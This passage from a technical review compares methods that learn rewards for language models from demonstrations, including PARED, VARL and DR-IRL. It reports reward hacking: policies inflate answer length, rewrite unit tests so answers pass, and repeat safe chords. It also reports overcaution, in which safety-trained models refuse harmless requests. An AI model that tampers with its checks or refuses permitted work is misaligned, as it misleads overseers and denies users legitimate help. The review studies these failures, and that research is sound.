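This multiplies the classifier's odds of "demonstration" by about 16. An answer that started at D = 0.5 ends at 0.94, and its reward rises from −0.69 to −0.06 without any improvement in quality. Because the weight on squared length is positive, each added token also increases the sum by more than the one before.

When the discriminator was fitted, the policy's answers were almost indistinguishable from the demonstrations, so these weights came from small differences between answers that were mostly far shorter. By the last measurement, AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the policy's answers usually outscored the demonstrations, although they had become very different in length.

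Refitting prevented this, as it did in distillation. In the online version, each new fit gives half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's answers from the last 30 steps, paired with demonstrations for the same prompts, with the most recent answers counting most. Keeping the original data serves much the same purpose as Ma and colleagues' pool of older negatives. Average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, AUC stayed near 0.54, and the final policy won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the one trained on the frozen reward.

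Leaving length out of the features worked about as well after SFT and didn't require refitting. The table shows win rates for Qwen with 4,000 demonstrations.

| Features | Starting policy | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Instruction-tuned | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Instruction-tuned | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

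Without the length feature, a policy that skipped SFT did as well as one that started from SFT, and 12.5 points better than it did with all eight features. The judge evaluated the two feature sets in separate batches, so this comparison needs some caution, but the 500-demonstration SFT model scored almost the same in both (57.9% and 58.0%). Length seems to have been a harmful feature from the start, and refitting only partly made up for it when the policy began without SFT. But dropping length isn't always better, since with 500 demonstrations, a policy that started from SFT and was trained without the length feature failed to improve on SFT.

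Choosing the features therefore requires some of the knowledge that the reward was supposed to learn from demonstrations. It was easy to guess that length might cause problems, but the next harmful feature may be less obvious. Tasks such as stories and code also need different features, as in VARL.

### Are preference labels really unnecessary?

Wiliński and colleagues describe PARED as needing no "task-specific preference annotations". This is accurate because nobody compares answers to the training prompts, but the judge model had already learned from human feedback. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with reward models "trained with human feedback data". Sanseviero and Schmid write in *Introducing Gemma 3* (2025) that this served to align the model with human preferences. Grading two answers to the same prompt also implies a preference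 between them, and a full PARED run needs about 160,000 grades, two for each of 80,000 answers.

The demonstrations probably carry human preferences as well. OpenAI lists information from users and human trainers among the training data for its GPT-5 models. Rewards have also shaped how these models write. Starting with GPT-5.1, they began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to rewards used to train a "Nerdy" personality. PARED's eight features can't reward goblins directly, an advantage over a discriminator that reads the text, but SFT on the same demonstrations could still teach a model to mention them.

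The "grades only" runs help show whether the demonstrations add anything to Gemma's grades. On Qwen without SFT, these runs were level with PARED, at 72.4% against 72.1%. After SFT, PARED was 12 points ahead. On Gemma 3 4B, however, the grades-only runs were ahead by 16.7 points without SFT and by 14.1 points after it. So the demonstrations made the reward clearly better in one of four cases and clearly worse in two.

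A simple average of the grades can score a sensible refusal the same as a harmful answer. Gemma's instructions require a helpfulness grade of 1 or 2 for any refusal. If a child asks how to make a weapon, a refusal graded 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness averages 5.5, and so does a full set of instructions graded 10 and 1. GPT-5.1's demonstrations for children contain many refusals, so the discriminator can learn from them that the demonstrator would choose low helpfulness with high harmlessness. This may be why training on the average lowered Qwen's win rate for children from 85.8% after SFT to 79.0%, while PARED raised it.

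On Gemma 3 4B, the demonstrations may not have been good enough to help. SFT on them brought no overall improvement, which suggests that the judge rated GPT-5.1's answers no higher than Gemma's own. A reward for resembling such demonstrations can hold the policy back, while a reward for higher grades does not have this limit.

Training a policy on a PARED reward without Gemma's grades would be a more direct test. Wiliński and colleagues did fit a discriminator to topic and length alone, and its scores correlated with length at 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children. This discriminator measured little besides length, so most of PARED's information about quality must come from the judge model. The demonstrations mainly determine how to combine the grades for each audience.

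The evaluation isn't fully independent of those grades either. The team used different model families as demonstrator, policy, grader and judge to reduce shared biases. But Google developed both Gemma 3, the grader, and Gemini, the judge, and Google DeepMind describes the two families as designed together. If they share biases, training on Gemma's grades would improve the policy's results more with Gemini as the judge than with human judges.

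### Matching features without a classifier

Energy-based fine-tuning avoids both the classifier and the judge model. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, published four months before PARED, take their features from inside a language model. A frozen copy of the starting policy reads the prompt and the answer, and the method records its internal activations at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network. Calling this list of numbers φ, training minimizes, for each prompt x, the squared distance between two averages:

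loss = ‖ E_policy[ φ(x, y′) ] − E_demonstrations[ φ(x, y) ] ‖².

To reduce it with reinforcement learning, the policy writes n continuations, and continuation i gets the reward

rᵢ = 2 φ(yᵢ)·φ(y) − [2/(n − 1)] Σ φ(yᵢ)·φ(yⱼ),

where y is the demonstration and the sum runs over the policy's other continuations. The reward is high if a continuation resembles the demonstration, and lower if it resembles the policy's other attempts. Without the second part, the policy could keep writing the same typical text.

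In the earlier example with two kinds of answer, suppose the features record only the kind, so that A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1). The demonstrator writes A 80% of the time, and the policy writes it 20% of the time. The average reward is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 for A and −1.2 for B. When the policy also writes A 80% of the time, both averages are zero. The reward adapts to the policy's current output, as a refitted discriminator's would, but without any refitting. In practice, Jelassi and colleagues also rescale the features so that a few large ones don't dominate, which changes the exact values.

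They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on code and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on translation. The table gives the percentage of coding problems solved and the COMET score, a standard translation score, when each model writes its most probable answer.

| Training | Code, from questions and solutions | Code, from raw programs | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 47.3 | 0.644 |
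| SFT | 48.3 | 50.4 | 0.717 |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic check | 53.5 | not possible | 0.697 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8 | 54.8 | 0.725 |

The automatic check was a set of unit tests for code, and word overlap with a reference for translation. Energy-based fine-tuning roughly matched training on unit tests without running any tests, and it also worked on raw programs that had none. After a first round of SFT, it scored 0.734 on translation, against 0.724 for training on word overlap. These are the best results from several settings for each method, so small differences mean little.

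This is better evidence than PARED's that demonstrations can provide a training signal without hidden preference labels. The feature network is a copy of a model with no instruction tuning or preference training, and replacing its weights with random ones lowered performance only modestly. For translation, the demonstrations were sentence pairs that people had curated.

The method also makes the length failure unlikely. During training, the policy writes only eight tokens at a time, starting from many points within a demonstration, so it can't raise its reward by writing more. But eight tokens rarely show whether a whole answer is well judged. The experiments also covered code and translation, not the choice between helping and refusing that mattered in PARED.

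Energy-based fine-tuning also doesn't produce a reward model that a developer could use elsewhere. Its reward compares each continuation with the demonstration for the same prompt, so it can't rank answers to a new prompt that has no demonstration. PARED's reward needs only the new answer's eight features, which makes best-of-N possible. A developer can also check its weights, because each belongs to a named feature. Energy-based fine-tuning uses thousands of activations without names, so if training went wrong, a developer would have a much harder time finding out why.

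## VARL: human demonstrations combined with automatic tests

PARED got most of its information about quality from a judge model's grades. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani et al., 2026) instead uses a verifier when one is available. In its method, VARL (verifier-gated adversarial reinforcement learning), the verifier checks whether an answer is correct, and a discriminator trained on demonstrations determines the size of the reward for a correct answer. VARL improved correctness about as much as training on the verifier alone, and kept answers closer to the demonstrations. Training on the discriminator alone reproduced the demonstrators' style but hardly improved correctness.

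### Multiplying the two scores

The reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = V(x, y) · D(x, φ(y)).

V is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration, and φ(y) is the discriminator's input, which may be the whole answer, part of it or a summary. A passing answer with D = 0.4 gets a reward of 0.4, and a failing answer gets 0 whatever the value of D.

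The obvious alternative to multiplying the scores is to add them. *AMP* (2021), a method for animating simulated characters, adds a task reward for what the character achieves to a discriminator's reward for how it moves. Adding requires a weight for each part, and cheating can still get more reward than honest work. Suppose a policy solves 20% of its problems honestly, and the discriminator scores its honest answers 0.5. The policy could also cheat the verifier every time, but the discriminator scores cheating answers only 0.02. With addition, an honest attempt gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average, and cheating gets 1 + 0.02 = 1.02. With multiplication, an honest attempt gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average, and cheating gets 1 × 0.02 = 0.02. Honest attempts get more reward under addition only if the policy solves more than 52% of the problems, compared with 4% under multiplication.

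When the two scores are multiplied, a passing answer with D near zero earns almost the same reward as a failing one, so correctness doesn't come strictly first, contrary to what the team suggests. A low value for either score makes the reward low. This is useful when the verifier is flawed, but it can also discourage a correct solution that no demonstrator would have written.

### Why the reward uses the probability

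Other rewards learned from demonstrations use the logit, log D − log(1 − D), which is negative whenever D is below 0.5. If the logit were multiplied by the test result, a correct answer with D = 0.1 would earn −2.2 and a wrong answer would earn zero, so the policy would get a higher reward for failing. PARED's reward, log D, would have the same problem.

The team compared four ways to turn D into a reward.

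| Reward for a passing answer | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.33 | 1 | 9.9 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Only the probability is both positive and bounded. The bound matters because a few extreme scores can otherwise dominate a training step.

The effect on the whole policy follows from the ideal discriminator. Let p be the distribution of features in the demonstrations, q their distribution among the policy's passing answers, and α the share of answers that pass. The average reward is then

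α Σ p(z) q(z) / ( p(z) + q(z) ).

The sum is at most 1/2, reached when p and q are equal. If A and B in the earlier example are two styles of correct answer, and the demonstrator uses A 80% of the time and the policy 20%, the sum is 0.32. A policy that passes half the time then earns 0.16. It could reach 0.25 by matching the demonstrator's styles or by raising its pass rate to 78%. With the logit, the sum becomes minus the reverse KL divergence, which is −0.83 in this example. The same policy would earn −0.42, and passing every time would lower that to −0.83.

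### Keeping the discriminator useful

The discriminator is a language model with a classification layer, trained alongside the policy. Only answers that passed the verifier serve as its negative samples. If it also trained on failed answers, it could distinguish them from demonstrations by their obvious mistakes, but the verifier already scores those answers zero.

Half of the negative samples come from recent passing answers and half from a random sample of all passing answers so far. The random sample can include tricks that the policy stopped using long ago, whereas Ma and colleagues' pool covered only the last 16 training steps. The team also pauses the discriminator's training whenever it classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. These measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

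### Fixing bugs without rewriting the program

The bug-fixing experiment used programs that people had submitted to coding competitions. Each of the 22,000 training examples contained a problem, a faulty Python program, unit tests and a human's corrected version, which served as the demonstration. On 500 new programs, VARL raised accuracy from about 50% to 65%. Training on the unit tests alone matched this accuracy, but VARL's edits were much smaller and closer to human fixes.

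One program had two bugs. It stored the result of Python's in-place sort method, which returns nothing, and it used a bitwise operator instead of the power operator. The SFT policy fixed the power operator but left the sorting bug. The policy trained only on unit tests replaced the program with a different one, which was also wrong. VARL's policy fixed both bugs and changed little else.

Small changes are easier to review, so programmers have good reason to prefer them, but unit tests don't reward them. A direct penalty on the number of changed lines might have worked too. Demonstrations are more valuable when the tests miss a preference that nobody can write as a formula.

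### More varied stories

Fiction is such a case. The demonstrations were 25,000 highly rated stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. The "verifier" was a Gemini model that picked the better of two stories. A separate judge, GPT-5.5, evaluated the trained policies on 200 new prompts. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from about 2% to 22%.

Training on the Gemini judge alone reached a slightly higher win rate but made the stories more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix of tones, genres and endings. SFT lowered the win rate because its stories tended to lose coherence and repeat themselves.

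This experiment still used preference labels, with Gemini's verdicts serving as the labels. One pass through the prompts, with eight stories per prompt, requires about 200,000 verdicts. The demonstrations made the labels less harmful to variety but didn't replace them.

### Summaries instead of raw text

For stories, the discriminator was given a summary of each story, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite under five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. When the team gave the discriminator the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung up and down during training, and the reward from the Gemini judge was lower.

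The swings probably occurred because the policy and the discriminator kept adapting to each other. If human stories are longer, the policy gets more reward for writing longer ones, until it overshoots and the retrained discriminator starts to score short ones higher. Wiliński and colleagues encountered the same shortcut with PARED's length feature. A summary hides the exact length and most of the wording, which also makes it harder to detect the source.

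But the summaries contain opinions as well as descriptions, because Gemini is told to assess whether the plot is well structured and whether the story is engaging and original. Some of the discriminator's apparent literary judgment may therefore come from Gemini, much as some of PARED's came from Gemma. Summaries that described plot and tone without assessing them would have separated Gemini's contribution from the discriminator's.

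### A test that the policy can rewrite

The third experiment tested whether demonstrations can protect against a flawed verifier. It used a puzzle from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) designed to make cheating easy to measure. The policy has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, it could answer (54/2) + 29. The policy receives a solution file and a test file, and it returns both. Training runs the returned solution against the returned test, so the policy can pass by changing the test to accept anything. Running the returned solutions against the original test shows the policy's true accuracy.

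OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them tampered with the puzzle. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them with SFT, then used the result as the starting policy for the other methods. VARL raised true accuracy from about 20% to 60%, close to what training on the original test achieved. Tampering rose briefly around step 30, then fell to a final rate of about 1%. With verifier training alone, the policy stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. Its tampering rate stayed above 96% even with a KL penalty keeping the policy near the SFT policy.

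The basic problem with the KL penalty is that it only weakly discourages a policy from exaggerating something the reference policy already does. If the SFT policy tampers 1% of the time, tampering every time incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6, multiplied by the penalty's weight. At 0.01, the largest weight the team tried, the penalty is 0.046, while the pass rate can rise by about 0.8. The weight would have to be about 0.17 to cancel that gain, and a penalty that strong would also hold back honest improvement. The team attributes the failure to the penalty working token by token, since a tampered answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. That explanation is incomplete, because the token penalties add up to the log ratio for the whole answer.

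Penalties can also compare the situations that policies reach instead of the actions they choose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports success with such penalties in several simulated environments. It too uses a discriminator to estimate the difference.

### Better than the demonstrators

VARL's policy tampered less often than its demonstrators did, which its theory doesn't predict. At the end of training, about 1.6% of the policy's passing answers were tampered, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. If all the puzzles are equally hard and the discriminator is perfect, it should give a tampered answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.016), or 0.86, and an honest passing answer about 0.48. An honest attempt succeeds only 60% of the time, so its average reward would be 0.29. Tampering would earn almost three times as much, and would remain the better strategy until it made up about a fifth of the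 passing answers.

The actual discriminator evidently didn't behave like this. One possible reason is that its store of older answers still contained tampered ones from around step 30, so it kept treating tampering as a sign of the policy. Another is that once the policy had almost stopped tampering, reinforcement learning had few tampered answers to reward. The result is encouraging, but it depends on imperfections in the training and might not hold for longer runs or demonstrators who cheat more.

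Simpler remedies exist for this particular puzzle. In Khalifa and colleagues' own experiments, only 1.2% of o4-mini's demonstrations tampered. SFT on them was still enough to make a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tamper in 96% of its answers after verifier training, although the same model hadn't learned to tamper without SFT. When they removed the tampered demonstrations first, tampering stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%. Subtracting reward whenever a file comparison revealed tampering also worked. (The 3-billion-parameter version, which VARL started from, learned to tamper about 60% of the time even without SFT.)

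All these remedies require someone to know what cheating looks like. VARL's discriminator can detect cheating without that knowledge if the cheating is unusual among the demonstrations and visible in the discriminator's input. VARL would be most useful against exploits the developer hadn't anticipated, but no experiment has yet compared it with the simpler remedies on such an exploit.

### What the discriminator teaches on its own

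Training on VARL's discriminator without the verifier kept tampering rare on the puzzle but did not meaningfully improve true accuracy. On stories, the policy stayed close to the human mix of features, but its win rate rose only marginally. In both cases, the policy learned from the demonstrations what answers usually look like, and the large gains in performance came only with the verifier.

This is expected of a discriminator that scores in a single step. The expression (54 − 2) + 29 looks as much like a solution as (54/2) + 29 does. To prefer the correct one, the discriminator would have to do the arithmetic, which is harder to learn than the demonstrator's habits.

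The limit may come from this kind of discriminator rather than from the demonstrations. Cai and colleagues taught correctness without a verifier, using a critic that reasons before it gives a verdict. On a version of the number puzzle with no test to tamper with, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 54.4% of the problems, compared with 40.7% after SFT and 57.7% after training with a verifier. When the critic had to choose without reasoning, the method lost almost all of its lead over SFT on a harder set of mathematics problems.

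Their critic also had access to the demonstration for the same problem, which in mathematics is close to having an answer key. But the method helped with poetry too. With GPT-5 as judge, a 7-billion-parameter policy beat human poems 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after SFT. VARL's discriminator-only result therefore shows only that a discriminator that doesn't reason about the answers is unlikely to learn much about quality from demonstrations, not that demonstrations can't teach it.

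### A second case, from music

Eight months before VARL, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) used a discriminator to limit a different kind of exploitation. Its policy plays chords to accompany a live melody without access to the upcoming notes. The task reward comes mainly from learned models that estimate how well the chords fit the melody. A policy trained on that reward learns to repeat a few safe chords, which score well but bore the musician.

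The team trained a discriminator to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in existing pop and folk songs, and added −log(1 − D) to the task reward, where D is the discriminator's output. The table shows how often the melody note belonged to the chord, and a diversity score that roughly counts the distinct patterns in the output.

| Training | Harmony, familiar collections | Diversity | Harmony, new collection | Diversity |
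|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, as in SFT | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity on familiar collections, and on the new collection it raised diversity to the level of the original songs. Over three training runs, the gain in diversity was clear, but the gain in harmony on familiar collections was about the size of the variation between runs. Both versions used a small KL penalty during training, which hadn't prevented the repetition.

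Twelve experienced musicians then played with the new system and with an earlier one that had no discriminator. They rated the new one significantly higher for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control. One said the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The earlier system had also trained on fewer songs, so the ratings, unlike the table, don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

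As with VARL's summaries, the discriminator worked better when given less input. Giving it the melody along with the chords lowered diversity on familiar collections from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467, perhaps because it could then memorize particular songs. The team summed the rewards, so their weights also mattered, and doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456.

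The discriminator also did not prevent at least one exploit. The task reward included rule-based penalties, such as one for invalid sequences. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties, the policy began to produce invalid chord sequences that still earned reward, even though the discriminator had trained on real songs throughout. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences stopped this.

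## DR-IRL: rewards from safety demonstrations

Zeng and colleagues' reward model became worse at judging safety after training on ordinary chat. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained reward models on refusals of harmful requests. Their method, DR-IRL, also gives harder prompts more weight when training the policy. After training, the policies resisted harmful requests much better and did slightly better at mathematics. But every demonstration is a refusal, and the evaluation doesn't test whether the policies also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

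### Seven thousand refusals

Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts for each of seven categories so that common kinds of harm would not crowd out rare ones. The categories are insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. The prompts came from two public collections, Do-Not-Answer and Safety-Prompts. The categories match those of Safety-Prompts, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, except that DR-IRL omits an eighth category, sensitive topics such as politics.

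The policy wrote its own demonstrations. For each prompt, Cheng and colleagues asked it why it had refused to answer and told it to reason in steps of at most five words. It replied with a few short notes, a separator and a final refusal. For Qwen, these notes averaged 18 tokens, compared with 75 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Because the researchers asked the policy to explain a refusal they assumed was right, the demonstrations don't show how to decide whether to refuse.

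Cheng and colleagues checked some of the demonstrations by hand, but even their published examples include a poor one. In response to a claim that rural children are less intelligent than city children, the model refused and cited a language barrier, a false excuse that a reward model trained on this example learns to score highly.

Other prompts may call for help instead of a refusal. Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the mental-health category by the harm a bad answer could do, not by the user's intent. Their examples include a parent whose child has died and a person who feels lonely and helpless every day. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which uses the same seven categories, gives the example "I feel like my life has no meaning." Turning such a person away could itself do harm, but DR-IRL's question would still require the model to justify a refusal.

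### One reward model for each kind of harm

Each category has its own reward model, which starts as a copy of the policy. Training follows the two-level method from *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, with the refusals as demonstrations and the policy's own answers as negative samples. Cheng and colleagues then freeze the seven reward models and use them to train the policy with GRPO.

The same model writes both answers, so the reward model can't tell them apart by differences in vocabulary between authors. It can still rely on the format of the demonstrations, which include short notes and a separator. Cheng and colleagues tested how often the DR-IRL reward models scored the prepared refusal above an ordinary reply from the model. They did so 91% of the time, compared with about 81% and 84% for preference-trained reward models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the DR-IRL reward models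 had trained on this task, and they could have identified the refusals by format alone. The test also used 1,000 prompts per category, as the training set did, so it may have reused the training prompts.

### How difficulty changes the policy update

The difficulty weight adapts a formula from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *DAMA*, a method for training models that read images. It has two parts. The first applies to a single prompt and uses a text encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how much the policy's answer and the demonstration differ in content. The second applies to a whole category and uses the average reward gap between demonstrations and the policy's answers. In simplified form, with δ for the difference in content and g for the reward gap, the weight is

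α = [ σ(δ) / σ(average δ) ] × [ σ(g) / σ(average g) ].

DR-IRL multiplies the standardized score that GRPO gives each answer by α:

Aᵢ = α × (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the average δ is 0.5 and the average gap is 1. A prompt with δ = 0.8, in a category with a gap of 2, gets a weight of 1.11 × 1.20, or about 1.34. A prompt with δ = 0.2, in a category with a gap of 0.5, gets 0.88 × 0.85, or about 0.75. For each prompt, the policy writes two refusals that score 2 and two harmful answers that score 0. Without weights, every refusal counts as +1 and every harmful answer as −1. The weights change these values to ±1.34 for the first prompt and ±0.75 for the second, so the first prompt has about 1.8 times as much influence as the second.

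The weight changes how much a prompt matters but not which answers are favoured. Multiplying the rewards by α would have no effect, because GRPO would divide α out. The weights are also fairly mild. If demonstrations outscore the policy's answers on average in every category, each sigmoid in the second part lies between 0.5 and 1, so that part can't make one category count more than twice as much as another.

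A larger weight makes the update larger in DR-IRL but smaller in DAMA. In DAMA, Lu and colleagues multiply DPO's β by the weight, which keeps the model closer to its reference, so pairs that are easy to tell apart change the model less. DR-IRL's approach makes sense if a large reward gap means that the policy still gives harmful answers. But the gap may also be large because the reward model can easily tell the two answers apart. Cheng and colleagues describe this inconsistently, calling prompts with a large weight easy in one place and hard in another.

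### Results on harmful requests and general tasks

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B and tested them with the evaluation that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed for *STAIR*, a rival method that teaches a model to reason about risks before it answers. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o grades the answers, and 1 is the best score. WildChat is the percentage of highly toxic prompts that the policy refuses, and GSM8K is the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems that it solves. "Demonstration rewards" means DR-IRL without the difficulty weights.

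| Training | StrongReject, Llama | StrongReject, Qwen | WildChat, Llama | WildChat, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.38 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 85.6 | 87.5 |
| SFT | 0.47 | 0.50 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 72.0 | 82.3 |
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.50 | 54.8 | 66.2 | 84.2 | 81.4 |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 0.85 | 69.9 | 80.6 | 87.6 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 0.81 | 0.52 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
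| Demonstration rewards | 0.89 | 0.60 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 0.88 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 88.1 | 89.7 |

DR-IRL has the best score in every column. It improved both safety and mathematics scores, whereas SFT and DPO lowered mathematics scores. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it raised Llama's accuracy from 2.5% to 6.6% and Qwen's from 3.8% to 4.5%. Against DRA, an attack that disguises the harmful request, it raised Llama's refusal rate from 26% to 65%, compared with 42% for STAIR.

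The lead over STAIR is less certain than it appears in the table. The figures for STAIR, SFT, DPO and the untrained models are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, so Cheng and colleagues apparently didn't rerun these baselines. Zhang and colleagues used 219 WildChat prompts, but none of the rates for GRPO, demonstration rewards or DR-IRL corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 219. The prompts or the scoring therefore probably differed, which could explain leads of one to four points on WildChat.

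### What demonstrations, balancing and weighting each contribute

The next table shows how much StrongReject scores rose with each change. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Change | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO's original reward replaced by demonstration rewards | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Difficulty weights added to demonstration rewards | +0.04 | +0.28 |
| Difficulty weights added to DPO | +0.08 | +0.07 |
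| Difficulty weights added to PPO | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The first row is the best evidence that the demonstrations help, but the new rewards combine several changes: different safety data, short written reasoning and a separate reward model for each category. The SFT baseline doesn't isolate the effect of reward learning either, because it used Zhang and colleagues' data instead of the 7,000 refusals. SFT on the refusals might have produced much of the same gain with far less compute.

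Difficulty weights helped in all six cases, and they also helped DPO and PPO, so their benefit doesn't depend on learning from demonstrations. The gain of 0.28 for Qwen is hard to explain, because it is more than three times as large as any other gain in the table and the weights change the balance between prompts only modestly. Adding the weights accounts for more than half of DR-IRL's improvement over the untrained Qwen model, so this result especially needs repeating with several random seeds.

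Splitting the reward model into seven made a smaller difference. With the difficulty weights in place, Llama scored 0.936 on StrongReject with seven reward models and 0.918 with a single one for all categories. Its refusal rate on WildChat was 74.2% with seven and 71.5% with one. Training seven took about 120 GPU-hours instead of 100.

Balancing the data was one of the paper's two main aims, but no experiment tests the effect of balancing. Such a test would require training on the same number of refusals in unequal proportions across kinds of harm, then comparing results for the rarest kinds. The comparison between one and seven reward models doesn't test this because both used balanced data.

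### Can single demonstrations beat preference pairs?

Cheng and colleagues start from the premise that demonstrations "can outperform pairwise preference data". They base this on *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, which didn't test the claim. Its main experiments compared reward learning from demonstrations with SFT and SPIN, two methods that also learn from demonstrations.

One of its experiments is more relevant to this report's question. The researchers took pairs from HH-RLHF, kept only the preferred answers, and trained on those as demonstrations. On new pairs, SFT gave the rejected answers higher probability than the preferred ones, while reward learning ranked them correctly. This suggests reward learning can learn more from demonstrations than SFT. But the comparison didn't include a model trained on the full pairs, and the researchers used human preferences to select the demonstrations.

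Sun and van der Schaar's DPO results offer more direct support, although the quality of GPT-4's answers may explain them.

DR-IRL's comparison with DPO can't settle the question, because half of the DPO baseline's 50,000 pairs were hardly preference data in the usual sense. For 22,000 harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answers that annotators had preferred with refusals written by GPT-4o. For another 3,000 jailbreak prompts, they paired GPT-4o's refusals with answers from the model being trained. The baseline therefore also learned safety from demonstrations, since GPT-4o's refusal was automatically treated as the preferred answer in all 25,000 pairs. The two answers in such a pair can be so easy to tell apart that DPO learns little about safety from them.

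### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model can become safer by refusing too much. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to detect excessive refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to gut a fish or build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to models reacting to particular words regardless of what the request means.

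DR-IRL trains its reward models on examples where refusing is better, such as when someone asks how to rob a store, but on none where refusing is worse. The simplest rule that fits this data is to score every refusal highly, even when the request is harmless. As written, the policy-training algorithm also samples only harmful prompts, so the policy is never penalized for refusing a harmless one.

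On XSTest, Llama refused 99.0% of prompts and Qwen refused 98.5%. But the evaluation that Cheng and colleagues adopted uses only the unsafe prompts, where more refusals mean a better score. A policy that refused everything would score 100%, and would do equally well on WildChat. The mathematics results show that the trained policies don't refuse everything, but they don't show whether the policies refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

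DR-IRL's results table omits two tests from Zhang and colleagues' evaluation that could have revealed some of the damage. One measures how well a model judges which personal information is appropriate to share. Llama's score on it fell from 0.42 to 0.05 after training with SACPO, a variant of DPO meant to balance safety and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues attributed the drop to refusals of harmless questions about privacy. The other test, AlpacaEval, compares a model's answers to general requests with GPT-4's. SFT on Zhang and colleagues' data lowered Llama's win rate from 26% to 9%.

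The number of refusals matters too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed safety demonstrations into 20,000 general instructions. A few hundred were enough to make the models much safer, but larger numbers made them refuse safe requests such as how to kill weeds. DR-IRL trains its reward models on 7,000 refusals and no general instructions. A developer could add helpful answers to harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the training data also includes cases where a refusal should score lower than a helpful answer.

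## AIHF: demonstrations and preference comparisons in one objective

DR-IRL's reward models had no examples in which refusing is the worse answer. Preference labels could supply such examples if they and the demonstrations train the same reward model. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which fits one reward model to both kinds of data at once. This can make good use of scarce labels, but the reward model can still favour the demonstrator's style unless some of the labels compare styles directly.

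### One reward for two kinds of data

AIHF looks for the reward r that maximizes

w E_demonstrations[ log π_r(y | x) ] + E_labels[ log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ) ],

where π_r is the best policy for r under a KL penalty. The first term comes from the two-level problem in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, and it rises when that policy gives the demonstrations higher probability. The second term is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. The developer chooses the weight w, which sets how much the demonstrations count. At w = 0 only the labels shape the reward, as in the standard pipeline, while a very large w amounts to learning from demonstrations alone.

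If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters is

w ( E_demonstrations[ ∇r ] − E_π_r[ ∇r ] ) + E_labels[ (1 − σ(d)) ( ∇r(winner) − ∇r(loser) ) ],

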